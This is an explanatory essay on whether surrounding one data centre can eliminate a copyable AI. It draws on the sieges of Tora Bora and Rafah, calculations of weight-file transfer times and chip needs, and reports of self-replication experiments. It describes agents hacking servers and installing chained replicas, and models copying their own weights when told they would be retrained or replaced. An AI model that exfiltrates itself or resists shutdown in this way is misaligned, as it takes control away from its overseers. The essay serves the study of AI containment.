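# Besieging an AI that can be copied: when surrounding one site works and when it does not

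## How a siege works and what it assumes about the defender

In a siege, a military force surrounds a place so that nothing gets in or out, to starve, capture or destroy whoever is inside, or to make them surrender. Armies have laid sieges in almost every era, usually against towns and fortresses too strong to take in a quick assault. The method relies on the fact that a person can be in only one place at a time, so a force that blocks every way out of that place traps the person.

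Unlike a human defender, an AI model can be copied. It is a file, and anyone with access to it can run a copy in another building. It is therefore unclear whether surrounding the data centre or bunker where a dangerous AI is running would stop the AI or only deprive it of that site. That depends on how much of what makes sieges of people succeed or fail also applies to an AI.

### The stages of a siege

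The besieger first closes the perimeter, a step military writers call investment. Troops must hold every road, path and tunnel around the place at once, because the defender needs only one gap. Besiegers have often built two lines of fortification, one facing inward to stop the garrison from breaking out and one facing outward to stop a relief army from breaking in.

Once the ring is closed, the besieger cuts off food, water, ammunition, reinforcements and messages. The defender then lives on whatever it has stored.

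The besieger can then wait or assault. Waiting loses few lives but takes a long time, during which the besieging army must feed itself and the defender's allies may arrive. An assault is quicker but bloodier. Many besiegers combine the two, bombarding the place and shrinking the area the defender holds while the people inside go hungry. The two sides also tend to negotiate during the siege, because they are close together for weeks and the balance between them keeps shifting.

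Unless an outside army rescues them, each defender surrenders, dies, is captured or escapes. If the besieger wanted to capture a particular person and that person escapes, the siege has failed, even if the besieger takes the site.

### Four assumptions about the defender

A besieger who expects this procedure to finish the defender is taking four things for granted:

1. Everything the defender needs in order to fight on is inside.
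2. Nothing can leave unseen.
3. What is inside runs down.
4. The defender would rather yield than face destruction.

Assumptions 1 and 2 matter most, because the besieger has no remedy if either fails. If the defender's real strength is somewhere else, or has slipped out, no amount of patience or firepower directed at the place will reach it. By contrast, the besieger can still kill a garrison that would rather die than yield, and can storm the walls if the garrison has enough food and water to outlast a siege.

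### Tora Bora, 2001

The American attempt to trap Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, failed because assumption 2 did not hold. In December 2001 he was in Tora Bora, a mountainous area of eastern Afghanistan about six miles long and six miles wide, where he had fortified the caves during the war against the Soviets. *Tora Bora Revisited* (2009), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, puts the consensus estimate of his force at around 1,000 fighters, though guesses ranged from 500 to 3,000. American aircraft flew as many as 100 strikes a day against them.

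Nobody closed the perimeter at Tora Bora. Fewer than 100 American commandos and CIA officers were there. Most of the ground force was about 2,000 militiamen under two Afghan warlords paid by the CIA, and the militiamen insisted on going back down the mountain every night. Pakistan lay a few miles to the south, and the American command relied on the Frontier Corps, a loosely organised Pakistani force, to cover that side. Henry Crumpton, who directed the CIA's Afghan campaign, asked General Tommy Franks, the American commander, to send more than 1,000 Marines to block the passes. Gary Berntsen, the CIA's senior paramilitary officer in the country, asked for 800 Army Rangers. Neither got the troops he requested. The commander of the Delta Force team, who writes under the name Dalton Fury, proposed scattering landmines along the passes, but his superiors rejected that too. The supply line also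 stayed partly open, as Afghan villagers brought the fighters food. Some villagers also sold the CIA information on the fighters' location.

On 11 December one of the warlords told Fury that al-Qaeda wanted to surrender and needed a twelve-hour ceasefire to come down the mountain. The special operations forces reluctantly agreed to stop bombing overnight. Nobody surrendered, and as many as 800 fighters escaped that night, according to intelligence estimates. Bin Laden stayed behind and wrote a will dated 14 December. About two days later he left with his bodyguards, crossing the passes on foot and horseback with help from Afghans and Pakistanis who had been paid in advance. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had interviewed him, thinks he left closer to the 14th. When one of the warlords declared victory on 17 December, the attackers held many abandoned caves and about 20 prisoners.

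Franks maintained for years that bin Laden might never have been there. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff reject this on strong evidence: radio intercepts of bin Laden's voice, a Pentagon document on a detainee who helped him escape, the official history of the Special Operations Command, and a 2003 audio tape in which he described surviving the bombing.

It is harder to say whether a proper encirclement would have held bin Laden. Peter Krause, a political scientist whose study the report draws on, estimated that an assault could have begun with as few as 500 troops, while blocking the exits needed about 1,500. Franks's deputy, General Michael DeLong, said the army had neither the helicopters nor the medical support. Franks objected that a large force would take weeks to assemble and that bin Laden might disappear in the meantime. Fury, who badly wanted to attack, partly agreed.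 He thought bin Laden would have left even earlier if he had heard that American troops were surrounding him. Surrounding a site takes time and is hard to hide, so a well-informed defender has a reason to leave before the troops are in place.

### Rafah, 2025–2026

In Rafah, at the southern end of Gaza, the besieger controlled the ground from the start. A ceasefire between Israel and the Palestinian armed group Hamas took effect on 10 October 2025, and Israeli troops withdrew behind a boundary called the Yellow Line. Some Hamas fighters were still in tunnels on the Israeli side. Estimates of their number vary. In Vanguard's *Hamas fighters trapped in Gaza tunnels* (2025), a Hamas member puts it at 60 to 80 and Israeli media at 100 to 200, while Israeli and American officials in Cyprus Mail's *Israel says it killed around 40 Hamas militants trapped in Gaza tunnels* (2025) say about 200. One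 tunnel that the Israeli military showed to reporters was more than 7 kilometres long and up to 25 metres deep, according to Arab News' *Israeli army takes journalists into a tunnel in a Gaza city* (2025).

Here the stores ran down much as expected under assumption 3. During the war Hamas had used couriers, some of them elderly men with donkey carts, to carry food, water and written orders between the tunnels. Deliveries to these fighters stopped when Israeli forces deployed along the Yellow Line. Ynet's *The terrorist diaries* prints notes that Israeli troops found underground, including one from late October in which a man wrote that he had seven dates left and water for one more day. The Israeli military chose which notes to release and had an interest in showing a beaten enemy, but sources quoted in *Scores of Hamas fighters escape from tunnels in Israeli-held part of Gaza* (Hendawi,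 2025) also said the men were short of water, food and ammunition. By late November thirst was driving them to the surface. Ynet's *Surrounded and out of supplies* reports that Israeli forces killed more than 20 and captured eight within a week. One prisoner told interrogators that he had been underground with a battalion commander, about 30 other men and ten bodies, and that those who ran were looking for food and water.

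As well as relying on thirst, the Israelis bombed the tunnels, dug for them and blew them up. This was slow work. Israel National News' *IDF concludes operation area near Rafah 'yellow line'* describes a brigade that spent about three months on it, killing dozens of fighters and dismantling, among much else, a tunnel route roughly one kilometre long.

Some of the men gave themselves up, but there was no general surrender, and the reasons complicate assumption 4. Egyptian mediators proposed that the fighters hand their weapons to Egypt and give details of the tunnels in return for safe passage, Arab News reported, but the armed wing of Hamas ruled out surrendering to Israel. Accounts differ on who was to blame for the deadlock. According to Hendawi, Hamas offered to send the men into exile and Israel insisted on unconditional surrender. The Jerusalem Post reported that Hamas rejected an Israeli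 offer because it did not want public scenes of surrender and feared that giving up weapons would weaken its position in talks over the rest of its arsenal. The Israeli terms went through foreign mediators to Hamas leaders outside the combat zone, according to The Media Line's *Israeli Official Says Hamas Members in Rafah Tunnel Were Offered Option*, and Hamas said it had been out of contact with its units in Rafah for months. If both statements are true, the leaders weighing the offer were not going thirsty themselves. Assumption 4 has to hold for whoever makes the decision, who may be outside the besieged area.

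Reports conflict on whether the ring held. On 3 December Hendawi, citing unnamed sources, reported that 200 to 300 fighters had escaped during the previous week, some past Israeli-backed militiamen whom Hamas had bribed and others through damaged tunnels that Hamas had repaired. Neither side commented. The figure calls for caution because it is at least as large as most estimates of how many men were there to begin with, and a week later Arab News carried a statement by Israeli and Egyptian officials that about 200 were still underground. Later in the winter the Israeli military spoke of several dozen. Al-Monitor's *Israel says killed four militants exiting Gaza tunnel* (2026) reports that Israeli troops killed four more who came out of a shaft shooting in February 2026. These numbers are inconsistent, but if even part of the escape story is right, bribed guards and repaired tunnels got men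 past an army that fully controlled the surface and watched constantly from the air. Hired militiamen at Tora Bora were also suspected of taking bribes.

Assumption 1 held for the trapped men, who had everything they needed to fight in the tunnels with them until it ran out, but it did not hold for Hamas as a whole. Israeli officials estimated in February 2026 that Hamas still had around 20,000 fighters in Gaza, so the siege could destroy the men under Rafah without coming near to destroying the organisation. A besieger has to know whether it is trying to eliminate the trapped force or the organisation it belongs to.

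### What changes when the defender can be copied

Bin Laden left the cave when he crossed into Pakistan, and each fighter who slipped away on the night of 11 December left one fewer on the mountain. But copying a model out of a data centre leaves the original in place, so the besieger now has one model inside the ring and another outside it.

Copying takes away evidence that besiegers normally rely on. The Americans could tell from bin Laden's voice on the radio that he had not yet left, and later from the empty caves that he had. Troops around a data centre could talk to the model inside, and even capture the machines intact, without learning whether a copy was running on another continent. A copy could also have left long before the first soldier arrived, which is impossible for a man who is still there when the siege begins. To be sure that nothing had got out, the besieger would need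 to account for every copy ever made.

What gets out depends on which part of the AI one means. The *weights* are the numbers, fixed by training, that make up an AI model and are stored in the file. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce output, which takes computers and electricity. An *instance* is one running process of a model, with its own conversation, memory and task. Many instances can run from the same weights at once. The *state* of an instance is whatever it has accumulated since it started, such as its memory, notes and half-finished work. A *harness* is the software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. *Exfiltration* means moving the weights out of a site without the permission of those who control them. An owner who stores a spare copy in another city has not exfiltrated the weights, but the effect for a besieger is much the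 same.

Suppose that a data centre is running 500 instances of a model, all working on one large project, and that someone exfiltrated a copy of the weights a month ago. Troops surround the building and cut the power. All 500 instances stop, and the project is lost unless their state was saved elsewhere. But anyone with the exfiltrated weights, suitable computers and a harness can still run new instances, which will have the same abilities but no memory of what the old ones were doing. The siege has stopped the project, at least until somebody starts it again, but it hasn't eliminated the model, if that was the besieger's aim.

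### The argument against besieging an AI

Two more terms are needed to state the argument. A *working copy* is a set of weights together with the software, hardware and power needed to run them. A *backup* is a stored copy of weights or state that is not running and needs someone or something to start it. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A siege eliminates an AI only if it leaves no working copy, and no backup that could become one, beyond the besieger's reach.
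2. A siege of one site reaches only what is at that site.
3. At least one working copy of the AI, or a backup that could become one, exists somewhere else and out of reach.
4. Therefore a siege of one site does not eliminate the AI.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 only defines elimination. Premise 2 holds whether the attackers cut off the building's supplies, storm it or destroy it from the air, as in the 2026 strikes on data centres. Premise 2 would need a qualification if the besieged machines were also keeping copies elsewhere running, for instance by paying for them or by holding part of a model that runs across several buildings.

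The argument depends most on premise 3, a factual claim that may be true of one AI and false of another. It does not follow from the fact that any file can be copied, because it's possible that no one has made a copy. Even if a copy exists, the weights do nothing until someone or something finds the machines to run them. Bin Laden, by contrast, needed a path, some helpers and a horse, and his escape was complete once he had crossed the mountains.

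If we weaken premise 3 to the claim that a copy may exist elsewhere, the conclusion becomes that the besieger cannot be sure of having eliminated the AI. That is still a serious problem. Fury's team left Tora Bora hoping that somebody would eventually dig bin Laden's body out of a cave, but he was alive in Pakistan at the time.

These premises imply that besieging one site cannot by itself eliminate the AI, but only where premise 3 is true. The stronger conclusion, that such a siege is pointless, also requires assuming that nothing short of elimination is worth having, and besiegers of people rarely think so. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff accept that removing bin Laden would not have ended the worldwide extremist threat, but they still regard his escape as a failure with serious consequences. Israel kept hunting the men under Rafah while thousands of other Hamas fighters were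 out of its reach.

The strong form would be right in one situation, where a copy outside could immediately do everything the besieged one was doing. The besieger would then spend the full effort of a siege and change nothing. Besides the stolen file, the outside copy would need comparable hardware, a harness, an up-to-date record of the state of every instance that mattered, and someone or something ready to start it.

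## What a model needs in order to run outside the site

To keep running after its data centre falls, a model needs seven things somewhere else: its weights, inference software, a harness, suitable chips, electricity, a network connection, and someone or something to pay for the machines and start it. The weights, software and harness are files, so anyone with access to them can copy them out. The other four have to be in place at the destination already. A besieger can therefore prevent a working copy either by stopping the files from leaving or by keeping them from reaching machines that could run them.

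### The parts that can be copied

The weights are the hardest part to replace. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, the French company Mistral trained its Large 4 model on 3,800 Nvidia chips, but four chips are enough to run the compressed version. Someone who obtains the weights can therefore run a model they could not have trained.

In the short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a model's weights reveal its architecture but little about how the developer trained it. He adds that a thief skilled enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the training methods too. If the thief hasn't, a siege that destroyed the developer's records would make it harder for anyone to build a successor, but a copy outside the site could still run.

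Inference software loads the weights onto the chips and passes text through them. vLLM is a free program that does this for many published models. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives an eight-line command for starting Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The command is short, but the vLLM team had to write new code for the model's unusual architecture and redesign how the program reuses earlier computation. Nobody outside the developer will have done that work for a secret model with an unusual design, so whoever takes its weights would also need to take the developer's inference code or write a replacement.

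The software also has to match the machines. vLLM's deployment guide, *Kimi K3*, calls for a specific software package and a recent Nvidia driver, and warns that on some AMD chips a mismatch between two settings can corrupt the output without producing an error. These problems are routine for an experienced engineer, but someone or something at the destination has to be able to solve them.

Harnesses for ordinary work are easy to get. Amazon built its Ergo model, released in December 2026, to work with existing coding tools such as Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, as Shivam (2026) reports in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. A harness that connected the model to a company's internal systems is harder to replace. Its code can be copied, but the copy has nothing to connect to if those systems were in the besieged building.

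### The parts that have to be found

Large models run on specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs) with a lot of fast memory. The number of chips determines how much work the outside copy can do. Banerjee thinks even a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI's prices with a stolen OpenAI model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. It could still use the model for its own purposes.

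Electricity is less of an obstacle for a single copy. A server with eight of these chips draws on the order of 10 kilowatts, which many commercial buildings can supply. The besieger can cut power to the building it has surrounded, but it would have to find a server elsewhere before it could cut the power there.

A model can run on a machine with no network connection. The machine needs a connection to receive weights sent from far away, and the model needs one to do anything beyond that machine, such as sending messages, using online services or earning money.

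Finally, someone or something has to start the model. Until then, the file on the outside disk is a backup. The owner, a thief, a customer or a human accomplice might start it. Another instance already running elsewhere might also do so, and models have carried out parts of this process in experiments. Rented machines also need regular payment. If the besieged instances were earning the money, the siege might still stop the outside copy once the account was empty.

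### File size and transfer time

The size of the file depends on how many parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) the model has, and on how many bits of storage each one takes. There are eight bits in a byte, so:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often train a model at 16 bits per parameter and then release versions at 8 or 4 bits, which are smaller and usually a little less accurate. This is called quantisation. Amazon published Ergo at all three sizes, so we can check the formula against the actual files. For 1.1 trillion parameters, the formula gives 2.2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits, 1.1 TB at 8 bits and 550 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits. The actual files are 2.22 TB, 1.17 TB and 626 GB, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. The 4-bit file is about 14% larger than predicted, probably because developers tend to keep some layers at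 higher precision, so the formula gives a minimum at 4 bits. NVIDIA, for example, keeps attention layers at 16 bits in the 4-bit version of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model.

Moving the file takes:

transfer time in seconds = file size in bits ÷ bandwidth in bits per second

Copying the weights of Mistral Small 4 over a good office connection, at 1 gigabit per second, takes about 16 minutes. The model has 119 billion parameters, and vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* describes weights stored at 8 bits each, so the file is about 119 GB. A byte is eight bits, so that is about 952 gigabits, which takes about 952 seconds to send at that speed.

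A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, roughly the size of Mistral Large 4, takes up 1.05 TB at 8 bits per parameter. Transferring it takes 2 hours 20 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, or 9.7 days at 10 megabits per second.

These times assume that the transfer uses the whole connection without interruption. Large data centres have much faster connections, and at 10 gigabits per second the same file would take 14 minutes. But someone trying to avoid notice may have to send it far more slowly than the connection allows. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate from experiments with small models that compression could cut the time needed to smuggle weights out of a data centre from months to days.

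### How many chips the copy needs

To run at a useful speed, a model normally has to fit in the memory of the chips it runs on. The minimum number of chips is therefore the model's file size divided by the memory per chip, rounded up. Spheron, which rents out chips, lists 80 GB of memory for Nvidia's H100, 141 GB for the H200 and 192 GB for the newer B200.

At 8 bits, the model of 1.05 trillion parameters needs at least 14 chips of 80 GB for the weights alone, since 1,050 ÷ 80 is a little over 13. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the model needs two servers. At 4 bits, the formula gives 525 GB, but Lautier puts the actual file for Mistral Large 4 at about 610 GB. A server with eight of these chips holds 640 GB, so the model barely fits on one, with about 30 GB left for everything else.

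Thirty gigabytes is not much, because each instance also needs memory for the text it is working on. The weights of Mistral Medium 3.5, for example, take up about 134 GB and fit on a single B200, but vLLM's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* recommends four of those chips because one leaves little room for long texts. Short texts and slow answers may be acceptable for keeping a single instance running, but not for carrying on the work of a whole data centre.

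The number of bits per parameter can also determine whether the model fits on one machine. Qwen3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 2.4 trillion parameters and takes up 4,892 GB at 16 bits, more than any single server on Amazon's cloud can hold, according to the *AWS Deployment Reference*. At 4 bits it takes up about 1,200 GB and fits on one server with eight B300 chips, according to HKU SPACE's *Deploying Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with vLLM*.

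| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Hardware that can run it | Source for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 8 | about 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2 H200 or 2 B200 | vLLM |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | 4 | about 610 GB | 1 hour 21 minutes | 4 B200 or 4 B300 | Lautier |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 4 | about 1.2 TB | 2 hours 40 minutes | 8 B300 | HKU SPACE |
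| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | at least 1.4 TB | at least 3 hours 7 minutes | 8 B300 or 16 B200 | vLLM |

So one or two servers are enough to run even the largest of these models. The servers don't need the newest chips either. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) includes a tested set-up for running Kimi K3 on two servers of the older H200. Lautier mentions still smaller versions of Mistral Large 4, compressed to between 1 and 2 bits per parameter. These take up 233 to 378 GB, which would fit in the memory of a high-end Apple desktop computer. Nobody has published measurements of how much ability the model loses at that size, so the desktop version may be less dangerous than the full model.

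Replacing everything that a besieged site was doing takes many more chips. In the earlier example, a data centre was running 500 instances of one model. Instances can share one copy of the weights in memory, but each needs additional computation and memory for its text. One of vLLM's benchmark set-ups for Kimi K3 uses 16 chips and goes up to 56 simultaneous requests. At that load, running 500 instances at once would take nine such groups, or 144 chips. This is a rough estimate, because the benchmark stopped at 56 requests and the chips may be able to handle more. But 144 chips are much harder to find at short notice than 16, so a besieger who cannot prevent the model from surviving may still be able to limit how many instances of it run.

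### Before and after the perimeter closes

A perimeter only affects what tries to cross it after it has closed. If a complete copy of the weights left the day before, holding the building for a year will not affect that copy. The besieger therefore has to close the perimeter before the last part of the file arrives somewhere else, which may happen well before any troops set out.

General Franks thought a large force would take weeks to assemble at Tora Bora. In two weeks, a connection of 10 megabits per second can carry about 1.5 TB, more than the whole 1.05 TB model. At 1 gigabit per second, copying the model takes 2 hours 20 minutes, so someone inside could start when the first vehicles appeared on the road and still finish if the troops took longer than that to cut the connection. It therefore makes more sense to cut a model's data links first, including any satellite and mobile connections,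 and to do so without warning, whereas besiegers of people close the roads first and deal with messages later. Limits on outgoing data would also help if they were in place long before the siege.

If the link goes down partway through the transfer, the part of the model that has arrived will normally not run, because inference needs every layer. The sender can resume if the connection comes back, so the besieger has to keep the link cut.

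A copy moved out early also goes out of date, because it lacks any later training and the current state of the instances inside. Once the weights are outside, updating that state takes very little bandwidth. Kimi K3 and Ergo can each work with up to about a million tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, which is roughly 4 megabytes of text. If each of the 500 instances had that much text to send, the total would be 2 GB, which would take 16 seconds at 1 gigabit per second or 27 minutes at 10 megabits per second. The new instances could read the text and continue the work, although any large data files the old ones were using would have to be sent separately. So if somebody had moved the weights out earlier, a connection too slow to move them in time could still be enough to save the work.

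#### Carrying out a storage device

Cutting the network does not stop someone from walking out with a drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold the 1.05 TB model, and copying it at 1 gigabyte per second takes less than 18 minutes. If the drive leaves before the perimeter closes, the effect is the same as an early network transfer, except that it may not show up in any record of network traffic.

After the perimeter closes, a drive holding the model has to be carried past the troops, just as a human fugitive would have to get past them, and they can search everyone who comes out. This is the one route on which the usual methods of a siege work more or less as intended. But a drive is easier to hide than a person, and it can stay in a wall for months without food or water. Hired militiamen at both Tora Bora and Rafah were suspected of taking bribes, and a courier with a drive could try to bribe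 the troops around the site.

#### Weights that are already public

If the developer has published the weights, nothing needs to leave the site. Mistral put the weights of Large 4 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, on 29 October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Anyone who has downloaded the file can keep it even if Hugging Face later removes it. Ergo's licence also lets users pass the weights on, according to Shivam. Surrounding one building that runs such a model would not eliminate it, because the besieger would have to find every person and company with a copy.

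The besieged AI may be a published model that was given extra training to make it more capable or more dangerous. The besieger then has to keep the modifications inside. Depending on how the developer made them, the file holding them can be much smaller than the full weights, and anyone who gets it out can combine it with the public model.

Most of the strongest models are not public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that published models match closed ones about four months later, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. So even a siege that eliminated every copy of a closed model might only delay the spread of similar abilities by a few months. But the estimate compares released models, and a besieged AI might be an unreleased one, further ahead of anything the public can download.

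## Tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves to other machines

A besieged AI that needs a human accomplice to start its outside copy is easier to contain, because the besieger can look for the accomplice. An AI that could get into another machine, copy its own files there and run them would not need an accomplice. Researchers have tested for this ability since at least 2023. In May 2026, one group described an AI that broke into three servers in a row and left a running copy of itself on each.

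### Tests up to 2025

In some earlier experiments, researchers gave the AI access to the destination machine. Xudong Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, copied itself in 70% of attempts. Air, Volkov and colleagues, who cite this figure in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), note that the agent already had direct access to the target machine. So a small model could install itself, but Pan's team did not test whether it could get into someone else's machine.

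RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, covered more of the process but tested separately whether a model can obtain resources, exfiltrate weights, set itself up on new computers and stay there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. These scores overstate how reliably the model succeeds, because a task counts as passed if any of ten attempts works. A model that succeeded once in every 15 attempts on average would still score about 50%. A real escape also requires every step to work in sequence. A model with an 80% chance at each of four steps would get through all four only 41% of the time.

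*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five tasks, such as leaving a program running in the background or copying the agent's code into a neighbouring container (an isolated software environment that behaves like a separate machine). The models succeeded in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. However, the models copied the agent's program, not any weights. The containers had about 2 GB of memory, far too little to run these models, so a copied program would still have needed to send requests to the same model on the developer's servers. If the developer switched off that model, both the original and the copy would stop.

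### Palisade Research's experiment

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, set out to test whether a model could carry out every step of copying itself, including breaking into the target. Each run used two containers on one server. The first held the agent and a set of model files, and the second, the target, ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers gave the agent a single prompt telling it to break into the target and install a full copy of the model and harness there, and did not intervene after that.

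They tracked eight milestones:

1. The agent finds the web application on the target.
2. It obtains a username and password.
3. It logs in to the target.
4. It gains full administrator control.
5. It finds the model files on its own machine.
6. It copies the weights to the target.
7. It starts the inference software there.
8. The new copy, or replica, answers requests.

A run counted as a success only if it reached the eighth milestone, at which the replica answers requests. This threshold is sensible because a run that ends at the sixth milestone has produced only a backup, not a working copy.

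The table gives the results for the first target. The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working replicas | Success rate excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
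| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The highest figure, 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, is for installing another company's model, not its own, on a machine it had broken into. The Claude and GPT models were running on their developers' servers, and the researchers reached them over the internet. These models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers put Qwen's weights on the first machine for them to copy. If Anthropic had switched off Opus 4.6 afterwards, the Qwen replicas would have kept running, but there would have been no copy of Opus on those machines.

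The Qwen models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B had the same success rate as GPT-5.4, and Air and colleagues take this as a sign that open models are close behind the leading closed ones. But the comparison is loose, because Qwen3.6-27B moved a smaller file, needed only one chip at the destination, and handed the second half of the job to a fresh agent, while GPT-5.4 did everything in one session. The samples are also small. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 50%.

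Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 19% to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B and from 33% to 15% for GPT-5.4. But a besieger shouldn't rely on refusals, because the Qwen models often refused under one wording of the prompt and complied under another, and anyone who holds a model's weights can train the refusals away.

#### Where the attempts failed

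The three versions of Claude Opus, released between May 2025 and February 2026, all took control of the target in almost every run, but Opus 4 copied the weights in only 8 of its 36 runs. Opus 4.5 copied them in 32 of 37 and started the inference software in 26, but the replica answered in only 6. Opus 4.6 copied the weights in 35 of 36 runs, and the replica answered in 29.

The hardest part for Opus 4.5 was getting a model to run once the file had arrived. This step involves problems with drivers and settings that an engineer at the destination would otherwise have to solve. The newest of the three models usually solved them by itself, so a besieger who lets the weights get out can't count on such problems to keep the copy from running.

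In a minority of runs, the agent worked out that the model was public and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine. Nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did it most often.

#### Copies that made further copies

The researchers next tested whether a replica could copy itself again. They saved the first target as a successful agent had left it, then had the replica attack a second target with a different flaw, and then a third. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If every copy had only one try, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, but in practice a copy that fails can try again for as long as its machine stays on.

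The researchers also ran a chain on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. The agent broke into the American one, installed its weights and harness, passed on the prompt and started the new copy, which then did the same to the machine in Finland. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers stopped it after the third copy, which was working and could have continued. They report this as a single demonstration, so we can't tell from it how often such a chain would succeed.

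Troops who surrounded the Canadian machine at the end of the test would have captured one of four copies. Each copy had its own weights and ran its own inference, so the other three did not depend on that machine. An AI could also make hundreds of attempts to copy itself in the two weeks an army might take to assemble.

#### How far the result carries over to real networks

The targets were deliberately easy. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as software that detects intruders. The prompt also named the target, so the agent didn't have to search for one. Outside the laboratory, an agent would need to find a server with both a security flaw and suitable chips, and few servers that anyone can reach from the internet have such chips. Air and colleagues think that finding one is probably the main obstacle. The largest model that copied itself needed two chips. A model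 that needs a server with eight could copy itself to fewer machines.

The researchers did not train any of the models for the task or tune the harness to it, and either step would probably have raised the success rates. Developers have since released stronger models, while giving replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic no longer treats replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, according to Air and colleagues, and OpenAI has moved it to a category that no longer delays a release.

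Everything in the experiment also depended on a network connection between the machines. If the besieger has cut every data link, the AI has no target to break into.

### Whether models try without being told to

Palisade's agents replicated because Palisade prompted them to. An AI under siege might have no such instruction, and the evidence on what models do unprompted is mixed. Success on AISI's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but AISI reported seeing no spontaneous attempts.

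Models have tried to copy themselves in experiments that gave them a reason to, and Air and colleagues list three cases. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity to take its own weights, the model did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Meinke and colleagues (2024) told models that their developers were about to replace them, and some tried to copy their weights to another server. Zhang and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a group of servers under heavy demand, and more than half of the models tried to replicate.

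A siege would be more like these experiments than like ordinary use, because the model may learn that people intend to shut it down and may have a task it can finish only if it keeps running. AISI's finding is therefore less reassuring for a besieger than for a company with an ordinary product. But the experiments created a tempting situation and gave the model an easy way to act on it, so their rates don't measure how likely a besieged model would be to try to escape.

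### Training a successor instead of copying a file

An AI that could not get its weights out might try to train a new model outside. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026) tested a version of this with very small models. Each model outputs a short program that, when run, trains a new model to output the same program. The simplest version of the program is 1,791 bytes long and produces a model with about 1.2 million parameters. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring programs were exact copies. Five of the nine leading models that Hintze asked could write such a program.

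A program of 1,791 bytes would get past almost any limit on outgoing data, but the models it produces contain no knowledge beyond the program itself. To test whether knowledge could also be passed on, Hintze trained a successor to Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, on text that Qwen3-0.6B had written. Training on 2 billion tokens took about two days on one H200 chip. On a set of standard tests, the successor's advantage over random guessing was only about a third of Qwen3-0.6B's.

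This would be a poor way out of a besieged building, because sending the parent's weights would take less data. Two billion tokens come to roughly 8 GB of text, while the weights are only 1.2 GB at 16 bits. The method also needs the parent to be running throughout the training, so a besieger could interrupt it by cutting the connection.

### Reach and residence

An AI's *reach* is the set of machines it can act on, and its *residence* is the set of machines that run its inference. If a model running in Virginia can delete files in Singapore, its reach extends to Singapore while its residence is in Virginia. Seizing the machines in Singapore would protect those files but leave the model running. Seizing the machines in Virginia would stop it, provided it wasn't running anywhere else.

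News reports can describe an AI as "escaping" when it extends either its residence or its reach. Palisade's Qwen agents extended their residence, because each new machine ran its own copy. The agents in the most serious incident of July 2026 extended their reach, but there is no sign that they extended their residence.

#### The Hugging Face incident

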